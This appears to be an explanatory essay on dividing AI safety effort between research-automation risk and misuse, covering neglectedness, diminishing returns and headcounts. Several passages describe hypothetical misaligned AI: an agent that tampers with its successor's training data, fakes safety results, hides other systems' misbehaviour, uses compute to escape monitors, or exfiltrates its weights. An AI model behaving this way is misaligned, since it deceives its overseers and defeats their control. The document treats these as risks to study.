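# Neglectedness and diminishing returns in dividing AI safety effort between research automation and misuse

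## What is being compared, and why did the comparison matter?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It is small next to the AI industry, so it matters how its researchers, engineers and policy staff divide their time. Between 2024 and 2026, much of the field turned to one danger, that AI systems would take over the work of improving AI and progress would then outrun anyone's ability to supervise it. One defence of this turn was that other people were already handling misuse. AI companies had trust-and-safety teams, which police what customers do with a product. Governments had agencies for cyberattacks and terrorism, and biosecurity bodies watched for engineered diseases. On this view, a newcomer to AI safety should choose the problem that fewer people were working on.

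### Research automation, misuse and structural risk

Research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI research and development. That work includes thinking up hypotheses, designing experiments, fixing bugs and watching training runs for crashes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term for anything from a coding assistant that saves an engineer an hour to a research process that AI systems drive from end to end.

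Research-automation risk is the danger that automating AI research speeds up AI progress so much that oversight, safeguards or the balance of power fail. In a made-up case, a company's AI agents write most of the code that trains its next model, and they make more changes in a day than the staff can read in a month. One model has picked up a goal that nobody wanted, and it adjusts the training data so that its successor has the goal too. The staff find out after the successor is running the company's servers. Several people at the Georgetown workshop worried about the general pattern, in which AI agents use an automated research process for their own ends.

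Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm. A hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking a city's water supply is misusing it.

Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives, competition or the distribution of power, with no single user or AI system at fault. Suppose two companies each want two more months to test a new model. Each expects the other to release first, so both skip the testing, and a flaw the tests would have caught shuts down the hospitals that bought the software. A more cautious chief executive at one of the companies would have faced the same pressure from the rival.

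### Where research automation fits among the four risk areas

A widely used classification from Google DeepMind sorts these dangers into four areas according to who, if anyone, intends harm (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. The paper's example is a system that gives confident answers it knows to be wrong but that human checkers cannot fault. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

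Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the areas overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. Their plan covers only these two areas and leaves out structural risks, which they consider harder for a developer to address.

Research automation appears earlier in the same paper as a background assumption called "acceleration", not as one of the four areas. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research will produce more and better AI systems, which will automate more research in a runaway loop. That would leave people very little calendar time to notice a problem and react. Treating research automation separately seems right, because the four areas are defined by the source of harm, whereas research automation is a process that could bring on a harm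 in any of them.

Toner and colleagues describe two ways it could do so. As AI systems take on more of the research, people understand and control less of it. And as research speeds up, people have less time to deal with the results. Both make misalignment harder to catch. But faster progress could also put cyberattacks and biological weapons within reach of more people, which is a misuse problem. It could also widen the gap between the systems a company keeps for itself and those available to everyone else, and so shift power towards a few companies.

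*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research nonprofit Forethought, extends the same idea. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, the world would face new weapons and possible takeover by AI, or by whoever controlled it, within a few years. The paper illustrates the problem by running the twentieth century at ten times its real speed while people think no faster than before. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

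Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows roughly 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the number of AI "researchers" the world could run grows about 25-fold a year. This growth goes unnoticed while AI does only a small share of the research. Once AI does as much as people do, the same growth rates imply that total research effort rises about thirteenfold in the next year.

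More research effort may not bring proportionally more progress, however, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A thousand brilliant AI researchers waiting for the same computers may achieve little more than a hundred. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article from around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought called limited computing power the strongest objection to the idea of a runaway loop driven by better software alone. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about how likely an explosive speed-up was and how high it should rank among the risks of AI, though most agreed that it was possible and that preparation should start now.

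The comparison in the title is awkward because misuse is a kind of harm, while research automation can lead to several kinds, including misuse. A researcher who slows or supervises automated AI research may therefore prevent a biological attack without working on biology.

### How research automation moved to the centre

The worry dates back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any human would set off an "intelligence explosion". OpenAI also warned of a model that improves itself in its 2023 safety framework. But there was little to observe until reasoning models and coding agents appeared. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, work through a problem in written steps before they answer. Coding agents write code, run it, read the error messages and try again, while a person checks on them occasionally.

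Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the change from inside one company. In March 2024 its best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that, twelve hours. When Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent. Anthropic warns that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity.

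Writing code is only part of research, so two other results bear more directly on the fear. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

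The second result concerns judgement, which many people expected to stay human for longer. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. This shows the models improving quickly, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had erred.

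Anthropic's scaling policy, which commits it to safeguards as its models grow stronger, now has a threshold for research automation. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, thought the company had already met it.

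That study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the closest look that outsiders have had at research automation inside a leading company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed some 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. Faster growth in computing power did not explain it. However, different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and adding other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check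 part of the conclusion.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's account is similar but includes more about what its agents cannot do. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Figures from November suggest that the agents still need supervision. According to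 Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks that involved inference, the running of trained models.

By the end of 2026, AI was substantially speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, and people were still choosing the direction of that research. Research automation had become a present concern for anyone deciding where to work in AI safety or which project to fund, but this did not mean that the next person should work on it.

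### The two arguments

That decision depends on marginal return, the good that one more unit of effort does. Suppose a dog has gone missing in a park, and each searcher covers a random fifth of the ground. If the dog is there, the first searcher has a 20 percent chance of finding it. The second adds only 16 percentage points, because the first has already searched some of the same ground. Once ten people are looking, an eleventh adds about 2. Even if the search as a whole is going very well, the eleventh person would do better to try the wood next door, where nobody has looked, if the dog is as likely to be there.

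The first argument is that the next safety researcher does more good working on research automation than on misuse. Companies, governments and biosecurity bodies already work on misuse, so one more person adds little there, while fewer people work on research automation. This assumes that the two dangers are about equally grave and equally open to progress. Because problems can differ in both respects, the usual formula for comparing them includes terms for scale and tractability.

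The second argument concerns how safety researchers are spread across problems. The field is small, and if most of its members work on one agenda (a line of research with shared methods and questions), the first to join take the best questions, and later ones repeat their work or take what is left. Each person who joins therefore makes joining less valuable for the next. At some point a researcher would do more good working on misuse or structural risk, even if research automation remains the greatest danger.

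Both arguments are simplified reconstructions, and advocates on either side would add qualifications. Both assume diminishing returns, meaning that each added unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Someone who argues that misuse has too many people for one more to matter must also accept that returns diminish as more people work on research automation. The two sides disagree about how many people are actually working on each problem and how much useful work remains. Both could be right if research automation as a whole has too few people while its most popular agenda has more than it can use.

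## When does less existing effort mean that extra effort does more good?

The case for prioritizing research automation over misuse moves from how many people already work on each problem to which one the next person should choose. That step comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where time and money do the most good. They commonly compare problems by importance (how much a solution would be worth), tractability (how readily extra effort brings progress) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem already gets).

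The standard account is *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the framework. 80,000 Hours developed it further with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

### The formula

The marginal return of one extra person is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three ratios, which it calls scale, solvability and neglectedness:

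good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person)

When we multiply the three ratios, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in effort" each appear once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per extra person. Suppose solving a problem would save 1,000 lives, so each percent solved saves 10. If increasing effort by 1 percent solves 0.1 percent of the problem, and 50 people already work on it, then adding one person increases effort by 2 percent and saves 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 lives.

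The middle ratio took its present form in two steps. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a similar formula from a model of research, which gave "tractability" a mathematical meaning. 80,000 Hours (2017) then replaced its qualitative scores for solvability with the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve.

The last ratio depends only on how much effort already exists, because adding one person to x people increases effort by a fraction 1/x. This is why the comparison includes a headcount. But the formula is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether small fields are better to join. A small field could have such low solvability that one more person would make almost no progress.

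### Why people assume logarithmic returns

To get from a headcount to a recommendation, one has to assume something about how good done grows with effort. The usual assumption is that it grows with the logarithm of effort. If x people work on a problem, and a is a constant that reflects how important and how tractable the problem is, then

good done = a × ln(x)

and the marginal return, which is the slope of that curve, is

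a ÷ x

If each doubling of a field does the same amount of good, an extra person does a tenth as much good in a field with ten times as many people. Growing a field from 50 people to 100 would then do as much good as growing it from 5,000 to 10,000, but would take 50 recruits instead of 5,000. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* turns this into a rule of thumb that, of two problems similar in scale, the one with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to make progress on.

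Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* makes the best theoretical case for the logarithm. In a simple example, a field has many separate questions, some of which take days and others years. There are about as many ten-day questions as hundred-day questions, and the hard ones are worth no more than the easy ones. Researchers who start with the easy questions might spend 100 days answering ten of them. The next ten take 1,000 days and bring the same benefit, and the ten after that take 10,000. Each tenfold rise in effort brings about the same gain, so the total benefit grows roughly as the logarithm of effort.

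Researchers who spread their effort evenly over all the questions in a field still solve the easy ones first, even if nobody knows in advance which those are. Cotton-Barratt tested this in a spreadsheet with 100 questions, each 5 percent harder than the one before. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the marginal return fell to about a quarter, close to the fifth expected if returns are logarithmic. The fit worsened as the questions ran out. When effort rose from 1,000 units to 2,000, the marginal return fell by a factor of 1.4 instead of the expected 2. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or the end of a field. The model also leaves out fields in which one discovery matters far more than all the others.

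The evidence from real fields is harder to interpret. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, points to drug approvals, falling production costs and the history of research. 80,000 Hours cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which four economists found that crop science, medicine and chip design all need more and more researchers to sustain the same percentage rate of progress. In the discussion beneath *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the post's author calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But each doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds some 58,000 times more transistors than before. Whether returns have diminished depends on whether the good done follows the percentage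 increase or the number added, and safety research has no agreed unit for measuring progress.

### Fifty people and five thousand

Suppose two equally important problems follow the same curve, with 50 people working on one and 5,000 on the other. If the curve is logarithmic, the next person adds a/50 in the small field and a/5,000 in the large one, so an extra person does 100 times as much good in the small field.

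If good done instead grows with the square root of effort, returns still diminish, but more slowly. When good done is b√x, the marginal return is b ÷ (2√x). Since √5,000 is ten times √50, the marginal return is only 10 times as high in the small field.

On both curves, the marginal return is inversely proportional to x raised to some power, which is 1 for the logarithm and 0.5 for the square root. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy in 2021 used a power of 0.375 to model donations through GiveWell, which recommends charities. On that curve, the small field's lead shrinks to less than 6 to 1. The same funder treats its grantmaking as logarithmic by default, which gives a lead of 100 to 1 for the same headcounts.

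The difference matters by 80,000 Hours' standard. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, and it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points. A lead of 100 to 1 is worth exactly four points, while a lead of 10 to 1 is worth two, which 80,000 Hours considers a close call.

An S-shaped curve can reverse the order. Such a curve starts almost flat, then steepens, then flattens again. One example is

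share of the problem solved = x² ÷ (x² + 5,000²)

on which 5,000 people solve half the problem and 50 people solve a hundredth of one percent. One more person solves about 0.0004 percent in the small field and 0.01 percent in the large one, so the large field wins by 25 to 1. It wins even though it has passed the steepest part of its curve and its returns are already diminishing. If 500 people are enough to solve half the problem, the small field leads again, by 100 to 1. The two fields tie when the halfway point is at about 1,670 people, and the headcounts contain no clue to where it is.

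Where extra effort does more good also depends on how many people are moving. On the first S-shaped curve, 5,000 newcomers would take the small problem from almost entirely unsolved to half solved, but would take the large one only from 50 percent solved to 80 percent. A crowd that could move together would therefore do more good in the small field, even though a single person would do more in the large one.

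### Oesterheld's objection

The example assumed that both problems follow the same curve. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, objects that real problems seldom do. The paper notes that people use "neglected" to mean three things: that more resources would fund promising work nobody is doing, that you care about the problem far more than society does, or that few people and little money are going to it. Only the first meaning is close to what someone choosing a problem wants to know. Oesterheld expects that most people use the other two because they are easier to measure. To get from those to the first meaning, people need a curve of diminishing returns whose scale and shape they usually don't know.

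The simpler of the two complications is scale, because returns tend to fall more slowly on larger problems. For example, 5,000 surveyors on an unmapped continent may duplicate less of each other's work than 100 on a small island. *Against neglectedness* (2017), another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point by comparing global governance with schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Building a robust system of world government would take vastly more work than eliminating the disease, so returns to work on governance should fall much more slowly.

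Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) that most problems worth considering are within a factor of ten of a typical problem's tractability, in either direction. He takes as typical a problem that has a 10 percent chance of being solved if effort doubles. With logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for the same 10 percent chance. Kwa thinks humanity could do better than that even at founding a colony on Mars. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and people rarely find such a problem that is also important and neglected. If Kwa is right, differences in tractability will seldom offset a hundredfold difference in headcount.

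His argument depends on returns being logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt, who had supplied the theory for this, commented beneath Kwa's post that it was essentially an "ignorance prior", a reasonable assumption for someone who knows nothing about how a problem is structured, to be revised as they learn more. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Doubling the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved nothing visible, since neither sum could get doses to billions of people, whereas doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had a good chance of solving the problem. Early money can still be valuable if it attracts later money, but the later money for COVID was coming anyway.

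### Can a problem have too few people?

Oesterheld's other complication, the shape of the returns curve, matters most for very small fields, because their returns may rise before they fall. A comment on saulius's *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) quotes Oesterheld's guess that the first $10,000 spent on most problems goes to organising, setting priorities and projects that later turn out to have been the wrong ones.

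saulius, who worked on animal welfare, had met this in practice. He had come across problems such as the treatment of fish used as bait, on which apparently nobody was working, and at first he counted that as an advantage. But whoever goes first has to build up the knowledge from nothing. They probably have to found an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, and then persuade donors to care about something they have never heard of. Someone who wants to support a suicide hotline can give money to one that already runs. saulius calls his point a minor argument against new causes, one that the value of learning about them can outweigh.

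In a podcast that saulius quotes, the philosopher William MacAskill applies the idea to AI. He argues that returns follow an S-curve, and that if nobody had thought about the risks of AI, the first people to worry about them would not have known what to do. In his view, the field had got past this stage by 2020, which was a reason to put more people into AI before starting on equally important problems such as war between great powers. The same reasoning can favour either misuse or research automation. Misuse already has institutions that newcomers can join right away. Research automation has few specialists, but they need not start from scratch because they can borrow many of their tools from the rest of AI safety.

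Donny Feng (2026) goes further, arguing that most real problems follow an S-curve, with a lag, a growth phase and a mature phase. Feng's main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, so the field is not neglected. Solar still supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and each round of investment made panels cheaper and the next round more useful. This is good evidence that a crowded field can keep improving, but weaker evidence about where the next dollar should go, because Feng does not estimate what it would do in a smaller field such as geothermal energy.

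80,000 Hours accepts part of this. It expects returns to diminish in broad areas, but allows that they can increase inside organisations and in fields with fewer than about 100 people. The small field in the example, with 50 people, falls within that exception. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only tens on each of many other risks from AI. Low headcounts make these smaller fields look the most attractive, but the usual reason for favouring such fields, that returns diminish as more people join, is least secure there.

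### Should people drop neglectedness altogether?

*Against neglectedness* makes the broadest case against using neglectedness. Some of its objections are to the formula. If nobody works on a problem, the first person is an infinite percentage increase, and the calculation breaks down. The middle terms also cancel, so any other quantity could replace them without changing the answer. And the percentage increase depends on how much other people gave. A gift of $100 on top of $100,000 is a 0.1 percent increase, while a gift of $200 on top of $1 million is a 0.02 percent increase, although the second donor gave twice as much.

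80,000 Hours replied, after seeing a draft, that solvability is an elasticity, which measures how much one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. On this reading, solvability is the share of a problem that 1 percent more effort would solve, starting from the present level of effort. If x people solve a share P(x) of the problem, and P′(x) is the slope of that curve, then solvability is x × P′(x) and neglectedness is 1/x. Their product is P′(x), the marginal return, for a curve of any shape. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) reaches the same result by treating the three factors as a chain of derivatives.

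This answers the charge that the formula assumes diminishing returns. It also shows how little of the work neglectedness does. In the example the two problems are equally important, so the other two factors settle the matter:

| Curve | Neglectedness, small field to large | Solvability, small field to large | Good done by one more person, small field to large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
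| Square root | 100 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 1 |
| S-shaped, half solved by 5,000 people | 100 to 1 | 1 to 2,500 | 1 to 25 |
| S-shaped, half solved by 500 people | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

Headcounts determine the neglectedness scores, which never change, so all the disagreement is about solvability. Anyone who gives both problems the same solvability score is in effect assuming that returns to effort are logarithmic. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that 80,000 Hours' own solvability scores were nearly constant across problems.

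A smaller flaw is that the formula uses the benefit of doubling the effort on a problem, while the decision is about adding one person. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* imagined villagers who each receive $2,000 in cash. A third thousand would bring each of them 3 units of benefit and a fourth would bring 2, out of a possible 15. Doubling the cash therefore solves a third of the problem. Since $1,000 is half of that doubling, the formula puts the benefit of the third thousand at 15 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2.5 units, instead of the true 3. On logarithmic curves, the formula understates the benefit by the same proportion for every problem, so the ranking of problems doesn't change.

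The essay's stronger criticism is that, in practice, people count a large headcount against a problem without asking how fast returns diminish there. 80,000 Hours listed the US government's spending of roughly $8 billion a year on climate change among the reasons not to work on it, and the essay describes people who dismissed the whole subject as "not very neglected". A crowded field may still have excellent openings if the people in it chose their projects badly. For example, only four of the 76 British animal charities in one list seemed to focus on factory farming. One commenter answered that returns diminish even when people choose at random, because a larger group will have taken more of the best projects by chance. That is true, but people who choose at random use up the best projects much more slowly than people who choose well.

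The essay argues that returns don't diminish on problems that pay off only at the end, such as finding a vaccine, because somebody has to do every hour of the work and so every hour counts equally. This holds if people know how much work there is. Suppose instead that the total could be anything from 1,000 person-years to about a million, and that each of the ten doublings in that range is equally likely to be the one that finishes the job. Each doubling then has a 10 percent chance, but the first takes 1,000 person-years and the last about 500,000, so an early year of work is some 500 times likelier to be the one that succeeds. Returns are therefore logarithmic again when the difficulty is uncertain in this way. They can stop being logarithmic when part of the difficulty is known. A post from the Global Priorities Project considers a task with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of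 work, and no effort below that level can finish it.

Defenders often say that neglectedness is only a way to decide which problems to look into first. The essay replies that 80,000 Hours treats it as an equal factor, multiplying it with the other two, and that even a shallow look at a problem is better evidence than neglectedness. This seems right. A newcomer would learn more about how much good extra effort would do by spending two days asking what a field's last ten recruits have achieved than by getting an exact count of everyone in it. The headcount is still useful to someone with twenty problems to consider in one afternoon.

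### Who else is choosing, and what they bring

The amount of effort a problem already gets can also be evidence of how much good that effort does. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes donors who all have the same values and knowledge, and who move money to wherever it does most good until the marginal return is equal everywhere. With logarithmic returns, the marginal return is a ÷ x, so a must be 100 times as large for a field with 5,000 people as for a field with 50. An extra person then does equal good in either field, and headcount doesn't predict marginal impact. Problems that get no money are the ones that all the donors have considered and rejected.

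Real donors are less careful than that and disagree about what matters, so neglectedness is still somewhat informative. The post advises looking for problems that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do. 80,000 Hours similarly says that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons, such as giving little weight to future generations. Companies and governments have hired many people to work on AI misuse. This is a reason to follow them if they had studied the catastrophic cases and found useful work to do, but not if they hired because everyday fraud and abuse cost them money.

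Crowding might also matter because someone else would have done the work anyway. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* defended the heuristic on this ground. The essay's author replied that whether someone else would do the work depends on how full a field is compared with what it needs. A person is easier to replace in a field with half the people it needs than in one with a third, even if the second has far more people.

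If a few unusual individuals solve most problems, as *Against neglectedness* maintains, then a person's fit with a field can outweigh any difference in crowding. 80,000 Hours already allows up to four points for personal fit, a factor of 100, which is enough to offset the small field's entire advantage on the logarithmic curve.

Money complicates the count further. 80,000 Hours advises scoring a problem by whichever resource is most plentiful, so one with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff counts as a $10 billion problem. But one of its staff, in a reply to *Against neglectedness*, suggested multiplying the square root of funding by the square root of talent. Under that formula, how a large budget changes what the next person adds depends on the returns curve. With logarithmic returns it makes no difference, and with square-root returns sixteen times the funding doubles what they add. On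 the S-shaped curves above, more funding makes the next person more useful up to the halfway point and less useful after it. Heavy government spending on preventing misuse could therefore have made a skilled newcomer to that work more valuable.

### What the headcount leaves open

If one field has 100 times as many people as another, anyone who recommends the larger one should be able to explain why extra effort would do more good there. The larger field's problem may be more important, its returns may diminish more slowly, the smaller field may not have got going yet, or a particular person's skills may suit the larger field better. Any of these could be enough. But without some knowledge of how returns change as a field grows, the headcount can't show how large the smaller field's advantage is, or even that it has one.

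The count of existing effort also has to include the right people. 80,000 Hours warns that a narrowly defined problem tends to look better than a broad one, as malaria does next to global health, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Someone who counts every fraud investigator as working on misuse has to count the harm from fraud too, while someone who cares only about catastrophe has to leave most of those investigators out. Effort aimed at something else can still help, as general biomedical research has probably done more against ageing than the few institutes devoted to it. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort and lowers the solvability score to allow for the rest. The alternative is to weight each person's work by how much it bears on the problem, which gives roughly the same answer if the weighting is applied to both factors.

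## How large was the effort on research automation?

There is no established headcount for work on research automation. Any estimate has to start from the size of the AI safety field and then count only the parts relevant to this risk. The second step matters more, because it can change the estimate from under a hundred people to more than a thousand.

### The size of the whole field

In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated, organisation by organisation, that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). About 600 did technical research, and about 500 did non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, he estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

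McAleese found the organisations with web searches and Google's AI tool Gemini Deep Research. He then used their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications to guess how many of their people worked on safety. The 70 entries on the technical list range from the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, to researchers who work alone. He says the largest categories are miscellaneous, the safety of large language models, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Research automation has no category of its own.

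Readers found both undercounts and overcounts in the list. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

The counts for AI companies are more doubtful. The list includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, a total of 90 at four of the largest developers. One reader believed that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40, and McAleese agreed that he could be missing many employees who work on safety part of the time. Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true technical number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the new count.

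In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and control (preventing harm from systems that may not). 80,000 Hours uses the same figure in its ranking of problems. Todd's estimate covers a narrower subject than McAleese's technical list but is still higher, which fits the suspicion that the list is too short. The field has also grown quickly. In January 2023, Hilton estimated in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that about 400 people were working directly on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

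Universities could make the field larger still. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post from 2020, starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists who work on AI, and asks how much of their research would help people control far more advanced systems. Its formula simplifies to

relevant share = (C × O + S) × L

C is the share of AI research that aims at new capabilities, and O is the part of that research that also makes present systems safer. S is the share of AI research that aims directly at making present systems safer. L is the part of all this safety work that carries over to much stronger systems.

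With made-up values of 80 percent for C, 5 percent each for O and S, and 10 percent for L, the relevant share is 0.9 percent, or 810 of 90,000 people. The post then values academic work at a fifth of dedicated work, which leaves the equivalent of 162 people. L multiplies everything else, so a reader who thinks nothing carries over gets an estimate of zero.

The post concluded that academics were then contributing about as much as the dedicated field. Several commenters thought this too generous, because people working on another problem seldom solve the hardest parts of this one. One pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well staffed just because many academics study animals.

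The academic contribution to research automation looks smaller. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases in November 2023 and selected 383 papers on making AI safer, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the second largest with monitoring AI systems, which is more relevant here. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and includes a paper on what happens when an agent can modify its own code, which is about as close as the review comes to research automation. The search predates coding agents, so academics may have moved closer to the subject since.

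Money was also scarce before the field turned to research automation. Open Philanthropy, probably the world's largest funder of AI safety, spent about $73 million on it in 2022. The next largest, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, spent about $7 million. The safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, together cost about $32 million a year, according to a 2023 estimate with a range of $19 million to $54 million. These sums are a poor guide to 2026, when a staffing change at one company could cost almost as much as Open Philanthropy's entire 2022 AI safety budget.

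### A narrow count and a broad count

The narrow count includes only people who measure research automation, forecast it or work out how to govern it. On McAleese's list, METR has 31 FTEs, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has 20, Forethought has 8, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, has 5, for a total of 64.

Some of those 64 people work mainly on other things, and if only a quarter of CSET's people count, the total falls to 49. Other adjustments would raise it. METR now names 27 technical and 6 operations staff in addition to its leaders and policy staff, so the list somewhat undercounts its staff. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test whether models can do AI research, among many other tasks.

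Company teams are the biggest unknown. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites five companies whose safety policies covered the risk by early 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. If each had ten people working on it, they would add 50 people to the count. A narrow count of about 100 is a reasonable guess, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

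The broad count adds alignment and control research that would help if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. Clymer and colleagues describe what could go wrong in that situation. A misaligned AI agent might tamper with its successor's training data, fake the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report another system's bad behaviour. It might also use computers meant for approved experiments to work on escaping its monitors. To prevent this, a company's staff would have to understand how their models are trained and tested, and notice when agents use computing power for something nobody asked for. They would also need security good enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing the models.

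Researchers in alignment, control, interpretability and security already work on all of this, mostly without calling it research automation. If all 1,000 people in Todd's figure are included, the total is about 1,100.

The two counts can support opposite conclusions. Suppose that 300 people work on preventing catastrophic misuse (an invented number), that the two problems are equally grave and equally tractable, and that returns are logarithmic. The result then depends on how much of an alignment or control researcher's work one counts towards research automation:

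| Share of each alignment or control researcher's work that counts | People on research automation | Good done by the next person, research automation to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None (narrow count) | 100 | 3 to 1 |
| 20 percent | 300 | 1 to 1 |
| All (broad count) | 1,100 | 1 to 3.7 |

The right share depends on which harm is the concern. If it is that a misaligned AI system will use automated research to pass its goals on to its successors, then most alignment research is relevant, so a share of 20 percent looks too low and research automation already gets substantial effort. Alignment research helps much less if the concern is that progress will outrun governments or that one company will pull far ahead of the rest. An AI system that did research and obeyed perfectly would still speed up progress, and its owner would still get the benefit. For those harms the narrow count is closer to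 the truth, and the people who call research automation neglected have a good case.

As with misuse, the count of people and the estimate of harm have to cover the same work. Someone who counts only the 100 people working on measurement, forecasts and rules should count only the harm that this work could prevent.

A headcount also leaves out the safety research that AI agents now do. The Anthropic agents that worked on supervising stronger models did the equivalent of about five months of full-time work by one person.

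### Did anyone choose this risk because others had misuse covered?

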